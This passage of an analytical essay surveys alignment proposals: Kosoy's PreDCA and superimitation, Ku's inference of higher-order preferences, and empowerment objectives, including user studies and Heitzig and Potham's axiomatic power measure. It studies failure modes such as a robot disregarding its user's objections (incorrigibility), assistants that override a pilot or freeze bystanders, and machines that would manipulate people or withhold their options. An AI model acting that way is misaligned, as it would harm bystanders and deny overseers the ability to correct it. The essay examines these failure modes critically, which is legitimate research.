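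The classification step labels each precursor benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should count as benign and animals as irrelevant. Malign precursors are hostile minds that might be simulating the robot's surroundings, and the robot would discard any hypothesis that contained one. Kosoy thought a classifier could use the measure of agency and a rough model of the human brain, but she had no concrete plan for building it. After classification, the robot combines the benign precursors' utility functions.

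To serve Ana rather than everyone who ever affected its creation, the robot could identify her by the causal connection between them. It would start in a room where she could read everything on its screen and its camera could see much of what she did. If a random change in either one's actions would quickly show up in the other's observations, she is probably the user. The designers would have to make sure no other agent was in the room.

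### Why changing people gains the machine nothing

The robot serves Ana as she was before it could influence her. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system could raise his ratings by converting him to conspiracy theories. PreDCA removes that incentive because it uses the utility function of the program that was running in Bob's head before the system started. Showing him conspiracy theories therefore still scores −100, however much he comes to enjoy them.

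The robot also can't build a new, easily satisfied agent and appoint it as the user, because an agent whose existence depends on the robot's own choices doesn't count as a precursor.

Even with the date fixed, the evidence can include more than what Ana had done by then, because if the robot knows her program, it knows how she would have responded to situations she never met. It has to reconstruct that program from present traces, some of which may be missing or fake. Destroying evidence wouldn't help the robot reach its goal, because that wouldn't change the past, but another person could still mislead it.

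This protection has the drawback that Carroll and colleagues noted for any reliance on initial preferences. If Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the robot would serve that version of him unless his original utility function favoured being corrected. Kosoy also lists "inherent incorrigibility" among PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the robot is confident that it has identified Ana and her utility function, it defers to her only as far as that function requires. As in the off-switch problem, if the robot has made a mistake, her objections may not change its plans, though here its confidence comes from a theory of who she used to be.

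### Superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a revised protocol that Kosoy first called Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation (COSI). *Superimitation* means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis, the machine identifies all the agents and then the user. It discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one, and infers the user's utility function in each of the others. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses.

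In an optional further step, the machine infers each possible user's beliefs as well as their goals, then looks for a policy that maximises the product of these users' gains over the policy it would otherwise have chosen. A very large gain for one possible user can't make up for no gain to another, because the product would then be zero.

The revision drops the separate classifier for malign precursors. Kosoy hopes to rely instead on a conjecture that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions. She would count the machine as successful if it approximately maximised the user's utility, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The robot can start from Ana's beliefs and update them on evidence she hasn't seen, so this standard doesn't limit it to what she knows.

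Kosoy points out that in superimitation, the robot can probably infer a utility function perfectly only from a perfect agent, who doesn't need help. Ana is imperfect, so the robot's errors about her goals could cancel the benefit of its better planning. Kosoy's most promising remedy is to give the robot more computing power than the person it imitates, but she has not yet proved that this produces a net gain.

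The robot also needs to know what counts as input and output for Ana's program. Her inputs could be light on her retinas or signals at the surface of her brain, and her inner monologue might count as input, output or neither. Kosoy expects the mathematics of agency to settle this, but she doesn't know what the answer would be for humans.

She described the protocol as informal in 2023 and planned to move to toy models, then to realistic ones, and finally to a working system. She hopes a superintelligence will eventually be built on it, but only after much more theory and tests on small models, and only when other projects are so close to producing an unaligned superintelligence that waiting longer is infeasible.

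The team has few people and little money for such a plan. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that used to host Kosoy's team, reported in mid-2025 that the team had become a separate organisation and that one researcher was leaving. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a group of two that spent about $400,000 in a year. Her request for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing.

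Her recent papers address a more basic obstacle, which is that no algorithm can compute $K(U)$ for every utility function. A usable measure of agency therefore needs a substitute. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, studies measures of complexity that might serve as one. For each measure, an efficient algorithm can predict a sequence of symbols with a provably limited number of mistakes when the sequence is simple by that measure. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a trade-off between the efficiency of such algorithms and the range of patterns they can express. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), also by Kosoy, studies learners that may give several answers at once.

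This is progress on a part the protocol needs, but Kosoy calls the setting of predictable sequences a toy model. She still has to extend the results to random processes and to agents that act. Identifying a human mind inside a model of the universe is much further away.

### Ku's higher-order preferences

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI also infers values from the workings of a mind, but it relies on people's standards for what to value. Ku outlined it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). The scheme assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the machine looks for the decision algorithm that the brain best fits. If $T$ is the physical step from one brain state $b$ to the next, $D$ is a step of the algorithm and $f$ translates brain states into beliefs, desires and decisions, then

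$$f(T(b))=D(f(b))$$

Suppose Ana sees rain and her brain then moves to a state in which she reaches for an umbrella. Her brain state when she sees the rain translates into a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry. Running the algorithm on that belief and desire should produce the same decision as translating the later state, which is to take the umbrella.

Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku adds criteria. The best algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour well, explains as much of it as possible, holds coherent beliefs and pursues its goals rationally. These criteria make the interpretation charitable, because the machine reads Ana as a reasonable person where the evidence allows.

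The algorithm includes *higher-order preferences*, which are about what to value or how to decide. Ana may be short with her neighbour when she is tired but believe that tiredness shouldn't affect how she treats people. Ku defines Ana's rational utility function as the one she would reach by making better decisions according to such standards, without unrelated distortions. It would reflect her coming to value patience because her standards require it, but not a distortion such as coming to dislike the neighbour because his voice resembles an old teacher's.

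To find this function, the machine simulates all the ways Ana's mind might continue and combines the utility functions they end with. It weights each continuation by how good its decisions are by her standards, how much it is still Ana, and how likely it is. Suppose it multiplies the three weights. A continuation in which she thinks carefully might get $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.162$, while one in which she absorbs her colleagues' opinions gets $0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.126$. The careful version has more influence although it is much less likely.

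A second procedure combines the results for different people into a compromise. Ku's first version used only rankings of outcomes, and a questioner pointed out that a ranking can't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that people's utility functions would have to rank gambles too.

A deeper objection is that people's basic norms may leave most of their moral views undetermined, and that some of the status games that shape those views instead reward people for refusing to reconsider. Ku accepts that people's views often don't follow from their norms, but replies that this is no problem for the theory, because first-order views matter only if the standards people appeal to in reflection support them. She thinks status games are a worse problem for Christiano's deliberator, since simulating a whole person preserves all their biases.

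Her reply works when Ana has a clear standard and fails to live up to it. It doesn't address cases where Ana's standards permit several conclusions, or where one of those standards is never to question her upbringing. Ku also simulates whole brains, because she decided they are too messy for the machine to extract the standards and apply them directly. The weights must then keep the biases out, and someone has to choose how much to penalize a wiser continuation of Ana for departing from her present character.

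Another critic doubted that a brain alone contains enough information to determine a person's goals. A thermostat's switch works the same way whether it is wired to a heater or an air conditioner, but the thermostat's apparent goal differs. Ku replied that a mind can refer to the outside world through its own reasoning, for example by representing "the cause of this sensation". That may work for Ana, who can think about causes, but the machine would have to interpret her thoughts correctly before it could tell what her desires are about.

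### What replaces the preference data

Neither scheme requires anyone to collect ratings, but in both the machine still infers what to do from human minds. PreDCA is close to inverse reinforcement learning, except that it uses a person's whole policy instead of recorded behaviour and has the machine identify that person. Ku assumes that the machine already has its model of the brain, but a real machine would have to learn or approximate that model from data about people.

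Moving it there lets the machine consider choices that Ana never faced and leaves it no ratings to manipulate, but also makes the inference harder to check. Developers can test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. They could test a model of Ana by checking whether it predicts what she does next, but two models that predict the same actions may disagree about which actions were mistakes.

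The designers derive in advance the rule for reading goals from a mind. For Kosoy, this means the penalty on complexity and the distribution of random policies. For Ku, it means the principle of charity and the weights on possible continuations. These choices are normative assumptions wherever they determine which parts of a person's behaviour the machine treats as error.

Kosoy accepts that alignment is a normative problem. She argues that calling an AI "good" or "safe" already presupposes that people have reasonably well-defined values, so a theory of alignment may assume this too. She adds that people usually change their behaviour when they learn it was irrational, which suggests that the irrationality was never part of what they wanted. This is a good reason to think that people have goals distinct from their mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the simplest good explanation of their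 behaviour will identify those goals.

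## Measuring people's influence over their surroundings

A robot that can't be sure what Ana wants could still try to preserve her ability to get it. Working lights and a front door that opens are useful whether she wants to read, cook or go out. The robot's designers then need a way to measure how much she can do.

### Channel capacity

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed such a measure for a different purpose, to give any organism the same utility function. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and in each case success brings more options. The paper also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realised the importance of mobility, the number of available moves. But counting moves isn't enough, because different moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results.

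Information theory has a quantity that handles both problems. *Channel capacity* is the largest amount of information that a noisy line can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the message and what its sensors register some steps later as the received signal. If $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is the later state, empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a,s}p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

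The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over every way of choosing actions, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

Suppose Ana can reach any of eight places in the next minute and always arrives at the one she chooses. If she chooses each place equally often, seeing where she ends up gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about her choice. No other way of choosing gives more. With sixteen places, the maximum would be 4 bits.

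Now suppose a switch turns the hall light on or off but leaves it in the wrong state 10% of the time. The best she can do is again to choose equally often, which gives

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.763-0.232=0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect switch gives her 1 bit of influence, so a fairly small chance of failure removes almost half of it. If the switch failed half the time, she would have no influence, because the light would be equally likely to be on or off whatever she chose.

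Empowerment counts influence whether or not it is useful, so a choice of eight colours for the hall light scores as high as a choice of eight careers. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an animal that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The animal would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing in the dark did it any good. This matters little for a theory of how sensors evolve, but it matters more for an objective, since a robot could easily raise Ana's score by installing a lamp with many settings.

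### From robot laws to shared control

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) suggests empowerment as a guide for robots that live and work with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Following them requires an understanding of "harm", a word whose meaning lawyers still dispute. Salge and Polani avoid the word. An injured person can do less, so a robot that maintains someone's empowerment has a reason to protect them from injury. It also has a reason to preserve itself if it maintains its own empowerment. Salge and Polani use related measures to guide how the robot responds to people's actions.

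Salge and Polani give some evidence that people care about empowerment. In a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. Salge and Polani want empowerment to guide a robot alongside its main job, and they don't claim that it is a complete account of ethical behaviour.

Later researchers made the human's empowerment the assistant's objective, or a large part of it. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment by simulating random futures. In one test, an assistant shared control of a spacecraft with a pilot in the game Lunar Lander, and the assistant's objective combined the game's reward with the pilot's empowerment. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer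 places to go.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure, the number of states another agent could reach. Their assistant learned to open a door for that agent without knowing its goal. But when the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that led to the other agent's reward, because the tunnel itself offered that agent few options.

Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) dropped the maximum from the definition. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information for the actions a person tends to take, which is easier to learn from data than the maximum. If Ana turns on a perfectly reliable light nine times out of ten, her channel capacity is 1 bit but her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If she always turns it on, her effective empowerment is zero. The measure therefore depends on her habits, and it rises when her choices become less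 predictable as well as when she gains new options.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

These assistants worked in grid worlds and simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These models often suggest a long block that is mostly right, and the programmer then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

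The training data are finished programs. Empower cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the text after the cut is, given the text before it. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the text before the cut, in tokens (words or fragments of words), and let $\hat\pi$ be the model's estimate. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation, of $i$ tokens, for which

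$$-\log_2\hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The first three have a combined probability of 0.85, the first four 0.51 and all five 0.05. Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32 in their simulated tests, which requires a combined probability above about 0.8, so the assistant would learn to write three tokens. In their user study they set it to 4, which lowers the requirement to 0.0625, so the assistant would write four.

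The connection with empowerment comes from an upper bound. If $\ell^H_{n+1}$ is the next token the programmer writes and $\ell^+$ is the future text, then

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n})\ \leq\ H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})\ \approx\ -\log_2\hat{\pi}(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

The left side is the programmer's effective empowerment, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the token is. When a token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the future, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant type it.

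This argument depends on several assumptions. It counts the influence of the next token but not of later choices. It assumes that a language model predicts what this programmer would write, and it estimates an average over everything they might have written from the one thing they did write. The training rule then applies that estimate to whole stretches of text. Even if all these assumptions hold, an upper bound can't show that unpredictable text is important. A programmer may be as likely to call a variable "total" as "sum", and that choice is as unpredictable as one between two algorithms. Empower also never measures whether the programmer can do more afterwards. It completes predictable text, which seems sensible for an assistant but is quite different from maximising anyone's channel capacity.

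In a simulated test on 554 programming problems, with Gemma 3 27B playing the programmer, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. Gemma had also written the training programs, so the assistant had already learned how that model writes code. But Empower also solved more problems than the alternatives when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the programmer.

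Eighteen people then tested the assistant trained with Empower against the same language model without that training, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person spent 25 minutes working alone on a Python problem and 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Result | Empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
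| Share who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 people out of 18. If nobody had a real preference, at least 14 would pick Empower about 1.5% of the time, which is the reported $p = 0.015$. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results for the rival, would give about 3%. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

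The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but people still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. Since Empower made fewer suggestions, the average person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's. People may have liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. The study is small, covers only competition-style problems and doesn't compare Empower with an assistant that learned from programmers' preferences, so it can't show that empowerment is the better objective.

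Empower also uses more human data than its description might suggest. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (ICML 2026) states in its abstract that the method "only requires offline examples of human-written text". The examples in the experiments were 4,138 solutions written by Gemma, which was itself trained on human-written text. The assistant in the user study started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. Ellis and colleagues also chose the threshold of 4 using a pilot study with human participants. Empower therefore removes human ratings from one stage of training, but earlier stages still depend on them.

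### Helping one person at another's expense

A household robot, unlike an assistant for a programmer working alone, usually has bystanders. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to people the assistant isn't trying to help. Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of simulated rooms on a 5×5 grid. A user and a bystander each walk to a target square, and each gets a new target after reaching the current one. Walls and boxes get in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The assistant's reward at each step is the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead.

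Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's total empowerment over an episode when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting slightly less. Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is one that acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the bystander has less influence than they would have had with the random assistant.

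They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability. For comparison, they also trained assistants to help the user reach their particular target, an objective they call goal inference. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
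| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could be chance in the first two rows, but they are far too large for that in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant pursuing empowerment has less reason to do this. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how they estimated empowerment as well as on the objective.

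The effect doesn't require power over other people. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's target, then stood on the target for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. Neither action was aimed at the bystander, whose empowerment was not part of the objective.

These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The rooms are tiny, and the generator places boxes next to the user so that there is something to help with. The percentages also count any loss of influence by the bystander, however small. Using a random assistant as the standard for comparison is also debatable. In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner and the trained assistant left them there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have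 moved the box by accident, even though the bystander would have been no better off with no assistant at all.

Yang and colleagues tested a possible remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 further layouts where each person needed a key before entering their target. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their targets, while the bystander reached theirs more often.

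Adding up bits is a choice about fairness. Suppose a robot could clear Ana's half of a storeroom by stacking her boxes in Ben's half. Ana would go from 4 reachable places to 8, and Ben from 4 to 2. She would gain 1 bit and he would lose 1, so the joint objective would stay the same. Adding up places instead would favour moving the boxes, because the total would rise from 8 to 10. Bits are logarithmic, so losing an option counts for more when a person has few. Many people would welcome that, but the definition of channel capacity does not justify it. Yang and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

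### The claim that empowerment is almost enough

All these assistants had limited abilities. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes human empowerment as the main objective for machines more capable than people. He relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as knowledge, wealth and survival. If nearly every long-term goal requires these, a machine can help people get them without a detailed model of what people value.

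Let $V(w_t)$ be how much a person values the world at time $t$ and $P(w_t)$ how much power they have in it. In replies to readers, Cannell claims that the plans which maximise each of these come together as the person becomes more patient:

$$\arg\max\sum_t\beta^tP(w_t)\ \approx\ \arg\max\sum_t\beta^tV(w_t)\quad\text{as }\beta\to 1$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. He accepts that this holds only for some utility functions. It is also a stronger claim than instrumental convergence. Someone who wants a house and someone who wants to travel may both start by saving, but their plans differ once they have the money.

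Cannell adds that such a machine would need little special engineering, because a selfish machine already has to estimate its own future power, and an altruistic one could feed people's situation into the same estimator. Any flaw in the estimate would hamper both. This argument seems to overlook a difference in how the two machines could detect errors. A machine that wants power in order to make paperclips can notice when a supposed gain in power is useless, because it doesn't lead to more paperclips. That check isn't available to a machine whose final goal is people's estimated power.

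Cannell's best argument is that people's values change, so errors in a detailed model of those values would grow over centuries, whereas power would remain useful to people however they changed. He concedes that selfish and altruistic machines would both begin by gathering resources, so people would struggle to tell them apart by their behaviour.

Cannell notes that a mirror increases people's influence over what they see, and so would raise empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. He prefers to measure influence over the state of the world. Even then, channel capacity doesn't depend on whether people know what each action does. If Ana stands at a door with a code lock and doesn't know the code, her empowerment is still 1 bit, the same as at an unlocked door, because some sequence of keys would open it. Cannell's own example is that anyone could gain billions of dollars in cryptocurrency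 by typing a fairly short string of characters into the internet now.

A reader took this further by imagining a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's channel capacity would be enormous, but they couldn't use it to bring about anything they wanted. Cannell proposes counting only outcomes that an agent could realistically plan to reach. Others measure power by the goals a person can attain, a quantity related to channel capacity. Both approaches require the machine to have more information about what people understand.

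An AI designed to empower others also needs a way to determine whose empowerment counts. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, said he had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. Cannell suggests that an AI might recognise agents broadly, perhaps including animals. He also concedes that an AI devoted to a few specific humans might try to end reproduction.

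### Whether people would get to spend their power

Byrnes (2022) argues in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people want power partly so that they can exchange it for other things, such as beauty, friendship and fun. His main objection is that a machine that wants them to have as much power as possible in the future has a reason to stop them from making that exchange.

Suppose Ana has $1,000, which would grow by 7% a year if she saved it, and each year of delay makes spending worth 10% less to her. After ten years she would have $1,967, but spending it then would be worth only about $686 to her today, so she should spend now. If each year of delay reduced the value by only 5%, waiting would be worth about $1,178. A robot designed only to maximize her future options would tell her to wait in both cases, and would still tell her to wait ten years later.

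The robot would also do better if Ana stopped wanting to spend. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's post, argued that such a machine would try to persuade or alter people until they wanted power for its own sake. It would push a kind person and a sadist towards the same final state. Byrnes asked how the formula could distinguish between a machine that gathers resources for someone and a machine that brainwashes them into gathering resources themselves, since both leave the person more powerful afterwards.

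Cannell replies that a machine more capable than people could create wealth itself more easily than it could reprogram them. He also argues that it would have to preserve a person's identity to empower that person at all. Finally, he suggests setting a date for the handover. If the machine's objective were to maximise people's power in 2048, how they used that power in 2049 wouldn't affect the objective.

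Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would avoid the problem he raised, but it creates others. The machine would still favor people saving until 2048, and it would have no reason to avoid arrangements that gave them more options that year and ruined them the next, such as enormous loans due in 2049. Cannell therefore also proposes a continuous schedule, with a discount rate and a model of short-term wants that the machine learns from people, which is why his title says "almost". This amendment is reasonable, but it brings back much of the learning that empowerment was supposed to replace. Byrnes suspects that if the learned part were good enough, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or even harmful.

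### Fun, suffering and the wish to give up options

Cannell thinks the conflict is smaller than it looks because evolution built most human drives as rough guides to empowerment. Curiosity leads to knowledge, status brings influence over other people, and popular video games let players gain increasing control. He makes exceptions for sex and for the feelings that bind people to family and allies. On this view, a machine that made people powerful would preserve most of what they enjoy.

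Byrnes accepts that fun may have evolved because it tended to make people more capable. But people want fun itself, and they want not to suffer, whether or not this helps them do anything else. A powerful optimiser would find the cases in which making people more capable conflicts with these wants. For example, if automatic contracts coordinated people better than trust and friendship do, a machine could increase people's power by setting up the contracts and removing their capacity for friendship. Cannell replies that the learned model of short-term wants would cover friendship, and that a cautious definition of "humanity" would stop the machine from changing people too much, but both of these safeguards are separate from empowerment.

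Suffering is a harder case for him. Suppose a painkiller would make Ana drowsy and reduce the things she could do this evening from eight to four. Taking it would reduce her measured influence by 1 bit, and the formula has no term for the pain. Severe pain also stops people from doing things, so a machine with this objective would often treat it, but only to the extent that it was disabling.

People also choose to have fewer options. One reader gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and also pointed to the Lunar Lander assistant that wouldn't land. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his claim. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would give the pilot the most options. He is right about the game, but his argument depends on landing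 leading to more options later, so it doesn't cover someone who wants to commit to a choice that will never do so.

A commenter called JenniferRM gave the most extreme example, asking what the machine would do if she decided she wanted to die after 500 years of a full and interesting life. Cannell answered that a machine devoted solely to her empowerment wouldn't want her to give up, though one that served humanity as a whole might allow it. She objected that if she had to negotiate with the machine to get something she might validly want, the design had failed. Cannell said no negotiation would be necessary, since the machine would want to give her power over itself. But if the machine adds up her empowerment over time, it has a reason to withhold any power she would use to end her life.

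Cannell also argues that a machine with ideal values would prevent suicide anyway. He imagines Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a small brain tumour that makes him want to die. The earlier Bob would want someone to stop this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. The argument is persuasive for Bob but much less so for someone with an incurable illness who has thought about the decision for years, and another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. The argument also appeals to idealised preferences, because it relies on what Bob would want if he were well. Maximising channel capacity would mean preventing suicide even for a person who, on full reflection, still wanted to die.

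## An objective built from axioms about human power

Channel capacity counts influence whether or not anyone could want it, which is why a lamp with many settings scores so well. A measure could instead count the goals a person could attain if they had them. Heitzig and Potham build an objective on this idea in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) and "aim to derive all formulas from first principles". They start from axioms, general conditions that an acceptable measure should meet, and work out which formulas satisfy them. Their inspiration is the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's welfare by what they are able to do. A robot pursuing this objective doesn't know what anyone wants and doesn't try to find out.

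### From one goal to one person's power

The robot has a world model, a list of goals that each person might have, and a model of how the person would act if they had each goal. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Ana is at the bakery. Every state must belong to at least one goal on the list.

Ana's *capability* to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is

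$$C_g(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the world model reaches its final state without the goal, the capability is 0. Suppose the bakery is two steps away, Ana would get there with probability 0.9, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.95. Her capability is then $0.95^2\times0.9$, or about 0.81.

Six axioms support this formula. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and it must rise when the prospects at the next step improve. The axioms determine only the general form $F(\mathbb{E}[f(C_g(s'))])$, where $F$ and $f$ are increasing functions. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose the simplest functions on pragmatic grounds, because the extra axioms needed to determine $F$ and $f$ would be hard to defend or complicated to state.

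Ana's individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The axioms determine much more of the formula here. Ana's power may depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and adding an unattainable goal must not change it. With two more technical conditions, this means that her power must depend on a sum of some function of her capabilities. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase her power, so the function has to curve upwards. Delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives her more power, so the function has to be $C^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta$ above 1. Finally, her power in two unconnected situations must add up, which requires the logarithm.

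If Ana can attain either of two goals for certain, she has 1 bit of power. If she can attain any of four goals with probability 0.5, and $\zeta=2$, the sum is $4\times0.5^2=1$ and she has 0 bits. The robot would therefore rather give her the two certain goals than the four uncertain ones. The axioms don't require $\zeta=2$. Heitzig and Potham prefer this value partly for its symmetry. When chance picks evenly among $k$ outcomes whatever Ana does, her power is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the $\log_2 k$ she would have with full control.

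This measure solves the problem of the door with a code lock. Ana's capability to get inside, unlike her channel capacity, depends on what she would actually type, so it is close to zero until someone tells her the code.

The most questionable axiom is the one that treats all goals alike. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Pattanaik and Xu showed that three plausible axioms imply that people's freedom must be compared by counting their options, a principle they called naive. Individual power improves on this count by giving less weight to unreliable and distant goals, but a choice of eight lamp colours still scores as high as a choice of eight careers if all sixteen are on the list of goals.

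### Combining people

Yang and colleagues found that an assistant devoted to one person's empowerment often reduced a bystander's, so a robot in a shared home needs a rule for combining people. Heitzig and Potham use

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ controls how strongly the objective favours the least powerful. Their axioms require that everyone counts equally, that more power for anyone raises $P$, and that adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves it unchanged. A further axiom says that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises $P$. Another says that some losses are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Together with conditions on delay and on unconnected situations, either of these last two is enough to force the formula.

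Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1 bit and $\xi=1$. The table shows what happens when Ben loses his bit and Ana gains.

| Ana's power | Ben's power | Sum inside the logarithm | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 0 bits | 0.125 + 1 = 1.125 | −0.17 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 0.001 + 1 = 1.001 | −0.001 |

Ben's term alone is now 1 and Ana's is always above zero, so the sum stays above 1 however powerful she becomes. No gain to her can make up for Ben's loss. In the storeroom example, moving the boxes would take Ana from 4 reachable places to 8 and Ben from 4 to 2. Adding bits made the robot indifferent to this change, but under the same setting as above, $P$ would fall from 1 to 0.68, so the robot leaves the boxes where they are.

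At $\xi=1$, this protection holds only against gains to one other person. If Cleo also starts with 1 bit, the sum is 1.5. If Ben drops to 0 and the two women rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25, so the robot would take away Ben's last choice. In general, gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit can't offset Ben's loss if $k\leq2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting Ben against gains to eight billion others would take a $\xi$ of about 33. Someone with one bit less than another person would then count more than eight billion times as much, so the robot would attend to almost nobody except the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

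### Time, uncertainty and the robot's choice

The robot also has to weigh present power against future power, and safe plans against risky ones. Its long-term measure is

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[X^{\rho}\right],\qquad X=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma_r^{\,n}\,2^{-\eta P_n}$$

where $P_n$ is the value of $P$ after $n$ more steps and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. At this stage the axioms leave the most important question open. They allow three kinds of formula, which make the robot favour an even spread of power over time, favour an uneven one, or ignore the difference. Heitzig and Potham choose an even spread ($\eta>0$) because that is how they want the robot to behave. They settle its attitude to uncertainty in the same way, by choosing $\rho>0$.

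The formula can also score an immediate end to history better than a long future in which people have power, because each moment adds a positive term to the sum and a larger sum means a lower score. Suppose one person has 5 bits of power at every moment of a very long future, with $\gamma_r=0.99$ and the other parameters set to 1. The sum is about $100/32$, or 3.1. If the history instead ends immediately in a state with no choices left, the sum is 1, which is a better score. To avoid this, the world model has to represent the aftermath of a catastrophe as a long series of moments without power, which brings the sum to about 100.

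The robot then favours actions with higher scores without always taking the best one. If $Q(a)$ is the long-term power it expects after action $a$, it chooses that action with probability

$$\pi_r(a)\propto2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

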